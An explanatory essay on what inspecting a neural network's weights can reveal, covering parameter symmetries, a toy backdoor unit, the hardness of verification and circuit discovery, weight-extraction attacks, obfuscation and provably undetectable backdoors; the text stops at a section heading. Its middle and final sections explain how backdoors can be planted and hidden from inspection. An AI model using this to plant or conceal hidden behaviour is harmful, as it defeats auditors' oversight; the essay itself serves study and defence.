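# How much can be learned about a neural network by inspecting its weights?

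## What does it mean to learn about a network from its weights?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small functions called units, or neurons. It takes in numbers (pixel brightnesses, a patient's age and blood values, codes that stand for words) and outputs other numbers. The function it computes depends on a list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The network in the example below has seven weights, and a large language model has many billions. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the units connect can calculate the network's output for any input. Inspection means trying to learn from this information what the network does, how it does it, and what it would do on inputs nobody has tried.

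Someone can have all of a network's weights without understanding them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task of understanding them to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. The inspector can see everything but has to work out what each quantity stands for, because the names that would explain it are missing.

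The question matters because more and more people rely on networks they did not train. Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Computation, not weight access* that hospitals and regulators increasingly receive clinical prediction models without the data behind them. Such a model may have learned from records that undercount deaths in one group of patients, and an auditor would want to detect that from the weights. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows the Commission to request a general-purpose model's weights when it evaluates the model. Weights can be stolen or leaked once shared, however, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, weigh that danger against the more accurate assessments that deep access permits. Whether deep access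 is worth the risk depends a good deal on how much an inspector can learn from the weights.

### Weights, activations and training

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a unit as a function σ(w·x + b). The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a number b (the bias, which counts among the weights here), and passes the total through a fixed activation function σ. A very common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit is active on an input when its output is above zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the network's input and its output are called hidden layers. Without activation functions, each output of the network would be just a weighted sum of the network's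 inputs plus a constant.

A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show most of what follows:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

The incoming weights of the two units are 1 and −1, and their biases are 0. The network multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight of 1, then adds the two products and a final bias of 0. That makes seven numbers. Running the network on one input is called a forward pass. On the input 3, the two units give 3 and 0, and the output is 3. On −4, they give 0 and 4, and the output is 4. The units' results are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same.

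A person chose the weights here to carry out a known computation, so this is a constructed network. Nearly all networks in use are trained networks, whose weights nobody chose. Training starts with random weights and a sample of inputs with their desired outputs. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm then computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. It adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process many times. Given pairs such as (−2, 2) and (5, 5), a network with 40 hidden units would probably end up computing something close to |x| over the range of the examples. It would have 121 untidy numbers, and its makers would have no record of which unit does what.

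Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised sample. In a popular version called low-rank adaptation, the original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training finds two thin matrices, U and V, whose product is added to give W + UV. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, U might be 1,000 by 8 and V 8 by 1,000, so training finds 16,000 numbers instead of a million. People often share U and V as a separate file, called an adapter, so an inspector may have only the change to look at.

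### One function, many sets of weights

Other weights give |x| just as well. Swap the two units, and the sum comes out the same. Or multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

0.1·ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

On the input 3, that unit's activation is now 30 instead of 3, and the output is still 3. (If the unit has a bias, it needs to be multiplied too.) In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) call this kind of change a symmetry, because it alters the weights but leaves the function the same on every input. A layer of d ReLU units has d! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units, and one can also rescale each unit by any positive factor. Rescaling doesn't work with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, but one can flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together.

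Language models have even looser symmetries. Their attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, compare words using two matrices called query and key. Only the product of the two affects the comparison, so one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the key matrix. A single entry of either matrix therefore means very little by itself.

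Some equivalents look nothing like the original. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) gives the formula |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x, and explains how to replace the bare x with a ReLU unit whose bias is large enough to keep it always active. With a bias of 100, the formula becomes 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 100) + 100, which equals |x| when x ≥ −100 and 100 when x < −100. A network can also contain units that have no effect. For example, ReLU(0·x − 1) is zero for every x, so its outgoing weight can be any number without changing the network's output.

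Reordering a network's units does not change its function, so a correct account of the function must still hold after the units are reordered. Liu and Yang use reordered and sign-flipped copies of a network to check whether an inspector has understood the function or only recognised a familiar pattern of numbers.

### A behaviour that testing misses

Now add a third hidden unit:

g(x) = |x| + 50·ReLU(x − 100)

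| Hidden unit | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight | Active when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x > 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | x < 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | 50 | x > 100 |

For inputs from −10 to 10, x − 100 lies between −110 and −90, so the new unit contributes exactly zero. A tester could try a million inputs in that range without being able to tell g from |x|. At 101, however, the output is 151, and at 110 it is 610. The last row of the table is enough to see that the unit switches on at 100 and adds 50 to the output for each increase of 1 in x beyond that. The unit is a toy version of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

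Changing the third unit's outgoing weight from 0 to 50 is what Zhao and colleagues call a data-dependent symmetry, a change that preserves the outputs on some set of inputs but not necessarily on others. Fine-tuning on inputs from −10 to 10 would not remove the unit either. A ReLU unit that is off has a gradient of zero, so training does not change its parameters unless the training method also shrinks all weights.

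Testing from outside can sometimes reveal such a thing. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Kording prove that one can often reconstruct the architecture and weights of a ReLU network from its outputs alone. Their method looks for kinks in the function, which occur at inputs where a unit switches on or off. The trouble in the example comes from the range of the tests, since the graph of g has kinks at 0 and at 100, and a tester who looks near 100 will find the second one.

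### Reading, running and querying

Public claims about language models that read weights have often confused different kinds of access, as Liu and Yang complain, so the terms need to be defined.

Weights-only reading means inspecting a network without running it. Under the rule in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), an inspector may analyze the weights in any way but may not run the network or any of its layers. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, is stricter and allows no tools, comparing the task to reading a program rather than watching a computation happen. White-box access means having the weights and being free to run the network and look at its activations. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also include gradients and the ability to fine-tune, which usually come with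 such access. With black-box access, an inspector can only send inputs and see outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of current third-party evaluations.

Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box access. It is a loose term for partial views, such as the probabilities behind each word a model produces. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat data and documentation as a separate category, which they call outside-the-box access. The narrower sense of white-box access matters here, because training data can reveal things that inspecting the weights would not.

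Reading only the weights is a slightly odd, self-imposed restriction, since anyone who has the weights and the architecture can also run the network. It is worth studying because running a network requires someone to choose the inputs, and reading its weights does not. In the three-unit network, a black-box tester who tries only inputs between −10 and 10 sees just |x|. A white-box inspector who runs the same inputs also sees that the third unit's activation is always 0. This is a weak hint, because a unit can be inactive for innocent reasons, but reading the weights reveals the trigger itself.

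### What an inspector may ask

The task a network was trained for is usually the easiest thing to find out. Much of the answer can come from the network's shape, before anyone looks at a weight. Ahmed observes that a network that takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and has ten outputs already looks like one for CIFAR-10, a well-known public set of small photographs. A correct answer may therefore show that the inspector knows the field, but little about their ability to read weights.

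A network's training data is harder to determine from its weights, and sometimes impossible. Two people could train networks on different samples of x and both end up with a network that computes |x|. Ahmed treats the meaning of each output as a related but separate question. An image classifier's weights may show that outputs 2 and 7 respond to similar things, but they don't contain the word "frog", because the link between an output's number and its name is a convention outside the network.

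The next question is a yes-or-no one: whether the network contains a hidden behaviour. An inspector can answer correctly by noticing that something is unusual without knowing what. The usual score for detectors is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Finding what triggers the behaviour is much harder. In the example, one division is enough, because a unit with incoming weight w and bias b switches at x = −b/w. But in a deep network, the inputs of a late unit are the activations of earlier units, and there is no such formula. Trying every input is also impractical. If a language model has 50,000 possible word pieces, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats identifying a tampered model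 and finding its trigger as separate achievements.

The hardest question is whether the network is certain never to do something. A test can find a counterexample, but testing can prove there are none only if there are few enough inputs to try them all. Inspecting the weights can prove it without trying every input, at least in principle. For example, the output of g is never negative, because activations cannot fall below zero and all three outgoing weights are positive. Bounding its output over a range is also possible, because a ReLU network is made of straight pieces. g has three, which meet at 0 and at 100, so it is enough to check the end points of each piece within the range. In larger networks, there can be too many pieces to check. Petersen and Zech show that deep networks can have exponentially more of them than shallow ones.

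This order is a rule of thumb for trained networks of realistic size. In the toy network, the "never" question can be answered in one line, and the question about data has no answer because there was no data.

### Obfuscation, effort and tool efficiency

How far an inspector gets with any of these questions depends on three things.

Obfuscation is whatever makes a network's computation hard to read from its weights. The third unit of g is easy to spot because −100 and 50 stand out among ones and zeros. If it is replaced with 5,000 units, each with an incoming weight of 0.01, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 1, the function is exactly the same but no number stands out. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* argues that ordinary training can hide a behaviour just as well, without anyone intending it. Trained networks also seem to represent more features (properties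 of the input) than they have units. This is called superposition, and it would explain why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To measure obfuscation, one can take two networks that compute the same function, one plain and one disguised, give both to the same inspector with the same tools, and compare how much work each takes to reach an equally good answer. The result holds only for those tools. A search for large numbers would miss the 5,000 units, but computing −b/w for every unit would reveal them, because each one gives 100.

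Effort can be measured in working hours, computing time, forward passes, or the amount of text a language model writes while it thinks. Each is easy to count, but there is no fixed rate for converting one into another, such as an engineer's hours into computing time. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension from access, and find that outside evaluators get anything from under a week to more than 20 working days. To measure how much effort matters, one would keep the network and the method the same, vary the amount of effort, and plot how the quality of the answer changes.

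Tool efficiency is how much correct understanding a method yields per unit of effort. It determines how much of the information in the weights is usable, meaning that an inspector with limited computation can extract it. Measuring it requires a ground truth, an independently known correct answer, because otherwise a fluent but wrong account would count as understanding. One can then compare the scores of several methods given the same network and budget. For finding the trigger in g, random tests between −10 and 10 have zero efficiency at any budget. A black-box tester who starts at 1 and keeps doubling the input detects the trigger on the eighth try, when an input of 128 gives 1,528 instead of the 128 that |x| would give. An inspector can find it in a few seconds by reading the third row of the table. In the 5,000-unit version, the doubling test works as well as before, but reading the weights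 by eye does not.

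## If the weights fix everything the network does, what is left to find out?

Anything that takes work to extract from the weights is left to find out, and in a large network that is nearly everything. The weights of g determine its output at 128, at a million and everywhere else, so in one sense they contain the answer to every question about that function. An encrypted letter contains its message in the same sense. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt an opponent's messages and read the plans in them, which doesn't help anyone with an ordinary computer.

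### How much the weights store

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A weight stored as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits, and only experiments can show how much of that capacity training uses.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, picking each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. The random choice makes the information in each fact easy to calculate. Naming one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. They trained language models from scratch on these texts and calculated, from how well each model recalled the facts, the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The models stored at least about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.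 Rounding the weights to 8 bits each lost nothing, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced the figure to 0.7. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights stores 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks hold together.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens (the word pieces that language models work with), each chosen from 2,048 options, so writing down a string takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model gives a string probability p, one can use the model to encode it in −log₂ p bits. Any saving on the 704 must come from memorization, because random strings have no pattern to learn. As the training set grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training in 32-bit instead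 of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on what the weights can store, since training may not find the best possible weights.

The figure depends heavily on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same method to another family of transformers (the architecture behind most language models) and gets 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives at least 2.00 bits per weight for low-rank adapters on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) doubt that a fixed figure exists, and argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little. In their one-layer models, the width (how many numbers represent each token) needed to memorize N random facts grew only with the logarithm of N, for N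 from 45 to 49,920. This doesn't show that a weight can hold more information than the bits used to store it, because the models also had a table with a row of weights for every entity, and that table grew with the number of facts. A few bits per weight still seems a fair working figure for large language models.

An inspector reading one bit per second would need about 440 years to read 14 billion bits. The researchers measured how much information the weights held by running the models and comparing the outputs with data they had made themselves, but they did not find out where in the weights any of it was. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the relation in reverse to estimate from outside how many weights a closed model has.

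### Too many inputs to check

Questions about behaviour can be harder to answer, because they often concern every possible input. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A machine that had run 10¹⁸ prompts a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

For ReLU networks, an inspector can do better than trying inputs by going through the combinations of units that are on and off. Within each combination the network is linear, so a standard method called linear programming can quickly determine whether any input there gives a forbidden output. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

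In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that no method is likely to escape this growth in every case. They studied whether, for a given network, some input within certain limits produces an output within certain other limits, and claimed that this problem is NP-complete. This means that a yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and that every other problem with this property can be translated into this one. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists think there is none.

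Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − x computes "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if none is. The network computes this for every clause and adds up the results. If there are 50 clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes the output 50. A fast method for checking all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

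The proof had a gap, though. Network inputs can be fractions, and if every input is ½, each clause adds up to 1½ and comes out true, whatever the puzzle. Katz and colleagues had added units to exclude fractions, but these still allowed ½. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) closed the gap by requiring |x − ½| = ½, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. (The two-unit absolute-value network, with its biases shifted, can compute the left side.) The paper also proved that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. According to the longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), it also stays hard if all weights and biases come from three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. So the difficulty doesn't require many layers or finely adjusted numbers.

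### Finding the units that do the work

An inspector may want a circuit instead of a guarantee. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out some identifiable step. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard many versions of the search for circuits are. One version looks for a sufficient circuit, a set of units that still produces the network's output when all other units are deleted. On the input 3, the first unit of g is a sufficient circuit because it gives 3 by itself, but matching g on all inputs requires all three units.

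Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete even for a single input. A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets of units, and no known method always avoids an exponential search through them. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is harder and belongs to a class above NP called Σ₂ᵖ, because even checking a proposed circuit means reasoning about all inputs. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

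Some more modest tasks are easy. For a given input, one can quickly find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one unit known to be indispensable, although other units may be superfluous. This can be done by deleting units one by one until the output changes, then putting the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues note that a well-known automated method also removes one component at a time, and suggest that this is why such methods find interesting circuits that often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a similar fragility in one discovery method, which returned markedly different circuits when researchers merely paraphrased the prompts for the same behaviour.

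### What hardness means for a particular network

NP-completeness means that any general method must be slow on some networks as they get larger, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. A particular network may still be quick to check. The three units of g have at most eight on/off combinations, and Sälzer and Lange prove that checking takes only polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on the number of ReLU units. A larger network may have some regularity that makes a short argument possible, just as g's positive outgoing weights make it easy to show that its output is never negative. Compact proofs depend on regularities like this, and use an understanding of a network's mechanism to shorten the proof of a guarantee about it.

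Katz and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Reluplex leaves a unit's on/off state undecided and splits the problem into two cases only when it gets stuck. The splits were never nested more than 69 deep. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about 1.5 million splits in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, and it found a counterexample to a different property.

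Proof times varied widely. For one input, proving that changes of up to 0.01 could not alter the advice took 6 seconds, while proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) has since extended the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and likewise notes that splitting is often unnecessary.

These are good results for networks with a few hundred units, but we can infer little from them about language models, which are vastly larger. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against this. Someone who wants to prevent inspection can also try to produce the hard cases deliberately, which is the idea behind cryptographic obfuscation.

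### Information that an inspector can use

The same weights can therefore tell one inspector a lot and another almost nothing. Shannon's information theory, the standard one, cannot express this difference because it puts no limit on computation. Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that does. Let X be what the inspector sees (here the weights), Y the correct answer to some question, and V the set of prediction methods that the inspector is able to carry out. A method f looks at X and gives each possible answer y a probability, f[X](y). The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is

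H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can achieve,

and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for an inspector who sees nothing. (Strictly, it is an infimum, since there may be no single best method.) The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The logarithm penalizes the method for giving the correct answer a low probability. The penalty is 0 bits if that probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%. If V contains every possible function, the formula reduces to Shannon's mutual information.

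Suppose that half the networks in a large batch contain a backdoor. Without looking at them, an inspector can do no better than say 50% each time, for a penalty of 1 bit. Now suppose the inspector reads the weights, gives an answer with 72% confidence each time, and is right 72% of the time. (An inspector whose confidence matches their success rate in this way is called calibrated.) The average penalty is

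0.72 × log₂(1/0.72) + 0.28 × log₂(1/0.28) ≈ 0.8555

so the inspector has gained about 0.14 of the 1 bit. That is surprisingly little for a score that sounds well above guessing. A calibrated inspector who is right 90% of the time gains 0.53 bits, and one who is right 99% of the time gains 0.92.

The success rate alone doesn't determine the gain. An inspector who recognises 44% of the networks with certainty and guesses on the rest is also right 72% of the time, but gains 0.44 bits. One who always claims 99% confidence but is right 72% of the time has an average penalty of 1.87 bits, which is worse than not looking. Usable information can't be negative, because V must include the option of ignoring X. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates a version of the measure for single cases, where it can be negative. For the inspector with 72% confidence, each right answer counts as a gain of 0.53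 bits and each wrong one as a loss of 0.84 bits.

In Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality says that no calculation on X can increase the information X gives about Y. This makes sense for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could have done the calculation anyway. But a calculation can increase usable information, which is the information an observer with limited computing power can extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which lets a reader make predictions from a text that was nearly useless before. Similarly, computing −b/w for the 5,000-unit version of g helps an inspector who only looks for large numbers. The weights already fixed the answer, but the calculation puts it in a form this inspector can recognize.

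How much one can learn from a set of weights therefore depends on the methods available to the inspector, and a new tool can change the answer even though the weights stay the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this idea to the activations inside networks, which may contain a lot of total information about a quantity but little usable information if they encode it in a very nonlinear way.

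The measure is also practical to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the error from using a limited sample typically falls as one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as many networks with known answers. The guarantee is weaker when V is very rich.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the content of a dataset, without reference to a particular question Y, into structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn, called epiplexity, and a remainder that looks random. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks entirely random to such an observer, even though a short program produced it. Another of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The games' rules and the training algorithm are short and it used no human games, so classical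 theory seems to imply that its weights contain hardly any information, yet they produce superhuman play. The paper measures what networks learn from data rather than what inspectors learn from weights, but the point probably applies to inspecting weights too. Weights that look like noise to one inspector may have plenty of structure for another with more computing time.

### Recovering the weights from queries

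Rolnick and Kording proposed recovering a ReLU network's weights from the kinks in its output, and cryptographers have developed this idea into full attacks. The attacker varies the input along a straight line and notes where the output has a kink, which happens when a unit switches on or off. Measuring how the slope changes there in different directions gives the unit's incoming weights up to a common factor. A further step determines on which side of the kink the unit is active. The attacker then moves on to the next layer.

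*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces how far such attacks have got. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a network with 100,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, or 1.2 million weights, but their experiments took the absolute values of the weights as given and recovered only the signs. Foerster and colleagues then found that recovering the absolute values was the bottleneck, and could not get past the third hidden layer.

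Liu and colleagues carried out a complete attack on a network with eight hidden layers of only eight units each, trained on CIFAR-10. It took about 930 million queries and nineteen and a half hours on one desktop processor. They recovered 99.9% of the weights that affect the output, but their copy had a relative error of at most 0.00036 on only about 73% of inputs. The two percentages differ because nearly all the weights are in the first layer, which was fully recovered, while a single missing weight in the fourth layer affects the output on 23% of inputs. With 16 units per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer because its estimates had become too imprecise.

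More queries don't always help recover a weight. A weight between two units has an effect only when both are on. If the later unit switches on or off only at inputs where the earlier one is off, no bend reveals that weight, although it may still affect the output for other inputs.

These attacks assume that the network consists entirely of fully connected ReLU layers, and that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw outputs at 64-bit precision. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues dropped the last assumption in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, using only the label that the network assigns, such as "dog" or "car". Their method follows the boundary between two labels until it bends, which again means that a unit has switched. They report extracting 935,370 weights from a network with 832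 units in four hidden layers, whereas the best earlier attack of this kind had managed four units. Liu and colleagues caution that the fourth layer of that network was unusually easy to extract because it compresses its input strongly.

Where extraction succeeds, being given the weights saves the inspector hundreds of millions of queries but adds no knowledge, because those queries would have yielded the same function. Either way, the weights still need interpreting. None of these attacks would recover a language model's weights, because language models have attention layers as well as ordinary ones, take tokens instead of arbitrary numbers, and have thousands of times more weights than any of the networks above.

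## Can a network be made unreadable on purpose?

In theory, one can rewrite any program, including a neural network, so that its inner workings become unreadable in a precise sense, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Some simple networks can also be given a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the weights will detect. But rewriting a language model this way would take far too much computation at present, and the backdoor proof covers only networks whose hidden units keep random weights. Other disguises take little computation to apply, but those that researchers have tried on small networks add little to the inspector's work.

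### What an obfuscator can hide

Cryptographers usually state their results for Boolean circuits, which are made of logic gates that work on zeros and ones. The results carry over to neural networks because ReLU units can act as gates, as they did in the translation of 3-SAT puzzles. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b" if a and b are each 0 or 1.

In *CS 594*, a university course on cryptography, Block (2026) describes an obfuscator as an algorithm that quickly turns a program into one with the same output on every input. An algorithm that returns the program unchanged would meet this description. It is harder to specify what the new program should hide.

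An ideal obfuscator would hide everything about a program except its outputs, so an inspector with the code could learn nothing more than a tester with black-box access. In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs, because for some functions any code that computes them reveals something that queries do not. The core of the proof uses two programs, C and D, and two long random passwords, α and β. C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only query C and D will get only zeros unless they guess a password, so they can't tell C from a program that always returns 0. But someone who has C's code can feed it to D and get a 1, however scrambled the code is. The full proof merges C and D into one program, and needs extra work for circuits,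 which are too small to take their own description as input.

Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, is a weaker standard. It requires that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no fast method can tell their obfuscated versions apart. If we pad the three-unit network g with useless units until it is as large as its 5,000-unit disguise, and then obfuscate both, no feasible inspection of either result could reveal which network it came from.

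This promise implies that obfuscating a program with iO hides any secret that a version of the same size can hide from every fast inspector. Obfuscating that version keeps the secret hidden, because inspectors could have run the obfuscator on it themselves. Fast inspectors can't tell its obfuscated form from that of any other version of the same size, so obfuscating the other versions must hide the secret too. iO could not hide the trigger of g, because a tester who keeps doubling the input finds it without looking at the weights.

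Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that iO is possible for all circuits of polynomial size if four problems are hard:

- Learning with errors (LWE). Someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations about it, modulo a prime, with a small random error in each result. The problem is to tell these results from random numbers. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover the secret.
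- Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields. This is similar, except that most of the equations are exact and a small fraction have completely random results.
- Breaking a very simple pseudorandom generator. The generator stretches n random bits into a longer string, of length n^(1+τ) for some τ > 0, and each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. The problem is to tell the string from a truly random one.
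- A problem called SXDH, about two mathematical groups linked by a special map. In either group, given g^x and g^y, one has to tell g^(xy) from g^z, where z is random.

The problems must be hard even for attackers whose running time grows almost exponentially, as 2^(n^c) for some c > 0. Still, this was a big step forward, because earlier constructions of iO relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptographers had broken several of them.

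### Backdoors that inspection cannot detect

A network with a backdoor and one without it compute different functions, so iO alone doesn't make them look alike. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about hiding the difference. In both, whoever plants the backdoor keeps a secret key that lets them change the network's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

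One theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Under this assumption, someone can add a backdoor to a network so that nobody without the key, even with access to the weights, can feasibly find a single input on which the original and altered networks differ. An inspector with the weights may well see that something has been added, because the construction doesn't hide the added machinery. They could then correctly conclude that the network has a hidden behaviour and still have no feasible way to find the trigger.

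The other theorem gives conditions under which an inspector cannot even tell that a network has a backdoor. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, whose incoming weights are random and whose outgoing weights are the only ones trained. The inspector has the architecture, all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used, and may use any polynomial-time method. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, the inspector cannot distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a single layer of random ReLU units, assuming that it is hard to find a group of points that are all connected to each other hidden in a random graph.

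The key to this backdoor is a list of numbers added to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use the backdoor themselves. A more important limitation is that in most networks the hidden weights are trained too, and nobody has shown that the backdoor would survive that.

However, further training does not reliably remove backdoors in general. The paper also proves that every network has an equivalent of similar size whose weights gradient descent cannot change, whatever the loss function. Averaging the network's answers over many slightly noisy copies of each input can help, provided the defender knows roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor needs.

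### What a defender can do

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Instead of declaring a network clean in advance, the defender watches it in use and has to flag the input that sets off the backdoor. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f, with outputs 0 and 1, and a distribution of inputs.
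2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could start with a function that already had an odd exception and "insert a backdoor" by removing that exception, and the defender couldn't tell which function was the original.

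A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given kind can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the defender loses about one game in a million, give or take that constant. The method is to learn the function afresh from a random sample of its outputs. Such a sample will probably miss a rare exception, so the relearned function gives the normal answer on x*, and the defender sees that the network's answer differs. Repeating this and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining errors. The bound is less comforting for large networks, because d grows with the number of weights.

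Defenders with limited time can use the same method if the functions belong to a class that can be learned efficiently. For circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than random guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

Looking inside beats relearning in one case, that of decision trees. A decision tree asks yes/no questions about the input bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If no path asks about the same bit twice, a random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k). Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^(−60). A random input lands at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000 × 2^(−30), about one in a million. If the trigger reaches depth p in the original tree and q in the altered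 one, the two trees disagree on every input that shares those p + q answers. These inputs make up at least a fraction 2^(−(p+q)) of all inputs, and the fraction can't exceed ε, so p + q must be at least 60. Since p is almost certainly below 30, q is above 30. The defender can therefore run the tree once and flag the input if it lands at depth 30 or more.

The same search, for parts that are active on the trigger and hardly ever otherwise, can fail on other kinds of program. Thomas Read wrote down a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, but in which every gate receives every combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so no part looks rare. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a rare part, so the disguise defeats one tool but not another, as with the 5,000-unit version of g.

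### Have the results of 2026 weakened the assumptions?

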